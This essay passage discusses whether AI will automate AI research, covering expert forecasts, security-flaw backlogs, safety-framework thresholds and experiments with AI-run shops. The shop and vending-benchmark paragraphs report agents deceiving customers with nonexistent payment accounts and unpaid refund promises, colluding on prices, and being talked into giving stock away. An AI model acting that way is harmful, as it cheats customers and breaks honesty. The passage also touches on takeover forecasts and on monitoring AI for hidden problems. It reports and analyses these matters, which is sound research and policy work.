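Patel's main reason is the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. He concedes that AI solves problems there without asking deep questions or founding new fields, but argues that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so unrelated proofs have limited value to them, while AI companies mostly want methods that work. AI could find many such methods through persistent trial and error, combined with knowledge of many neighboring fields. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told him that people could have invented it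 two years earlier because the main ingredients were already known. That is easier to see in hindsight, and researchers at the time also had many combinations to try that would have failed.

One objection is that AI research lacks anything as dependable as a proof checker. Cindy Wu, whom Patel quotes in a later episode, argued that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies by pointing to measures such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods invented for one purpose often work for others. Researchers built the transformer for translation, but it also works well for generating images.

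Patel also commissioned a study of why the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, has become more effective since 2019. Better data explained more of the improvement than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, work that an AI researcher could do without expertise in any other field.

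These replies work well for the first stage of training, where the measure is nearly the same as the goal. They are weaker for abilities that nobody can yet measure well, such as judging a research plan or managing people. Systems with nearly perfect benchmark scores still fail at many tasks that companies give them, so a model that improves AI on the available measures may improve it much less at everything else.

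Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil doubts that better AI on a fixed pool of computers can keep improving itself long enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months, and he thinks the evidence that it can is too weak to justify much confidence. In terms of the growth model, he expects k either to fall below zero early or never to exceed it.

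Erdil's two figures are consistent. If the explosion happens, full automation comes early. In the other 80% of cases, he presumably expects it to come later, once there are more computers, more data and better robots. He still expects AI in 2027 to beat any video game on the Steam store and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who debated Erdil, puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 above 50%. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

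These forecasts are closer in practice than they look, because a 20% chance of an explosion and a 55% chance both justify planning for one. Patel says that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on this. Erdil's doubts seem justified, because the estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 and the compute question is open. But METR's results make an early explosion seem more likely than it did a year ago, and 20% within two or three years is already high for something so drastic.

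### When discovery outruns repair

In most fields, an invention is useful only after people have tested, approved and installed it. If AI speeds up only discovery, inventions pile up waiting to be tested.

Computer security already has this problem. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws that AI had found. It counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). According to the ledger, then, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the total, though some of the other flaws may have been reported recently, or fixed but not yet recorded.

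A modest increase in the number of flaws found can cause a large backlog. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a program can fix 20 flaws a month but receive 22 reports, so their backlog grows by two a month. If AI doubles the reports to 44, the backlog grows by 24 a month, 12 times as fast. An attacker with a similar AI might also find any flaw that remains unfixed.

AI can write repairs too, but a maintainer still has to check that a repair works and doesn't break anything else. Even the best model in Anthropic's comparison on FrontierCode 2.0 produced changes a maintainer would accept only about half the time, and the same few people have to spend time reviewing the rest.

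Mathematicians have a milder version of the problem, with hundreds of proofs that nobody has read. It would probably be more serious in medicine, because if AI proposed a hundred times as many promising drugs, the number of patients available for trials would not grow to match. Better predictions could remove some of the weak candidates early.

Level 4 would probably change the world unevenly. The effects would come first in fields where computers can check the results and people can adopt them by updating software. Much AI research meets both conditions, which is one reason to expect AI itself to advance sooner than medicine or construction.

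### Thresholds for automated AI research

The three leading US developers each have a voluntary safety framework with thresholds for AI research automation. None of the thresholds mentions Level 4. The table gives the thresholds from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) and, as Zinner describes it, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

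| Company | Threshold based on what AI can do | Threshold based on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An agent that is superhuman as a research scientist | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
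| Anthropic | A model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | AI plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the rate of progress, and further acceleration seems likely |
| Google DeepMind | AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost | The use of AI makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |

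The same evidence can cross one company's threshold and fall far short of another's. Progress at twice the old rate meets Anthropic's threshold if AI is a large part of the cause, but OpenAI's "Critical" threshold requires progress at five times the 2024 rate. Crossing OpenAI's threshold also has the more severe consequence, since its framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

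Anthropic said on November 10, 2026 that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Zinner traces the statement through the documents for the company's stock offering. In the first, from October 26, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

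It makes sense to base a warning on expectations, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waited for them would act too late. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, while the public version said only that it was below 2. Even so, Zinner notes, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed it. The measurements are too noisy for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful, so a company could honestly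 conclude either that its models had crossed the threshold or that they had not.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to watch for dangerous behavior by staff and AI systems, and testing its models more systematically for hidden problems. In its policy, Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone. The company is preparing a separate framework on the pace of AI development for January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

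Slowing AI research may take more than restricting one model. In August 2026, OpenAI required its researchers to run GPT-6 Astra only in more secure environments. OpenAI reports that the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, but that other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. A limit on the pace of AI research would therefore have to cover the computers, or all the models that run on them.

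### Whether Level 5 follows from Level 4

OpenAI's Level 5 is AI that can do the work of an organization. Xue compares such a system to a "group CEO". It would have to decide what the organization should do, divide money and work among many people or agents, and adjust its plans when conditions change. It would also have to deal with customers and suppliers whose interests differ from its own, including some who would try to cheat it.

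A system could reach Level 4 in mathematics without any of this. For example, nobody tries to talk it into a bad proof. Patel observes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job.

An AI system could run an organization, which is Level 5, without being able to invent things, which is Level 4, as Manheim's objection to the order of the levels implies. Most of the experiments with AI-run organizations have involved small shops, which rarely invent anything.

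In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, ordered from suppliers and talked to customers, while people did the physical work. It found suppliers for unusual requests, but the shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts and told them to pay into an account that didn't exist.

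In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase that used newer models, better tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of this to simple procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The chief executive helped less, because it approved most requests for lenient treatment. Staff could still talk the agents into bad ideas, and Wall Street Journal reporters who tested a similar machine persuaded it to give away its stock.

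Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine business for a year. Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in February 2026 with an average final balance of about $8,000, but Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Opus 4.6 promised customers refunds that it never paid and agreed on prices with competitors. A real company that did this could face legal action, so the balance overstates how well the agent ran the business.

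TheAgentCompany, a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, simulates a small software company where agents do 175 tasks, such as writing code, screening job applicants and getting information from simulated colleagues. The best agent completed 24% of the tasks in December 2024, and a later agent completed about 30% in 2025. The tasks are ones an employee would do, so even a perfect score would not show that AI could run the company.

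All these results come from models that developers have since replaced, and current models would probably do better. The shop went from failing to roughly profitable in less than a year. But a shop with one refrigerator is a very small organization, and none of the experiments required an agent to hire people, borrow money or answer to a regulator.

Level 4 could still lead to Level 5 indirectly. If AI takes over AI research and the feedback is strong, the resulting systems might learn to manage an organization much as earlier ones learned to program. An AI company might be the first large organization that AI could run, because so much of its work happens on computers. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agents' effort for every workday of human labor. But people still set the priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or release a system.
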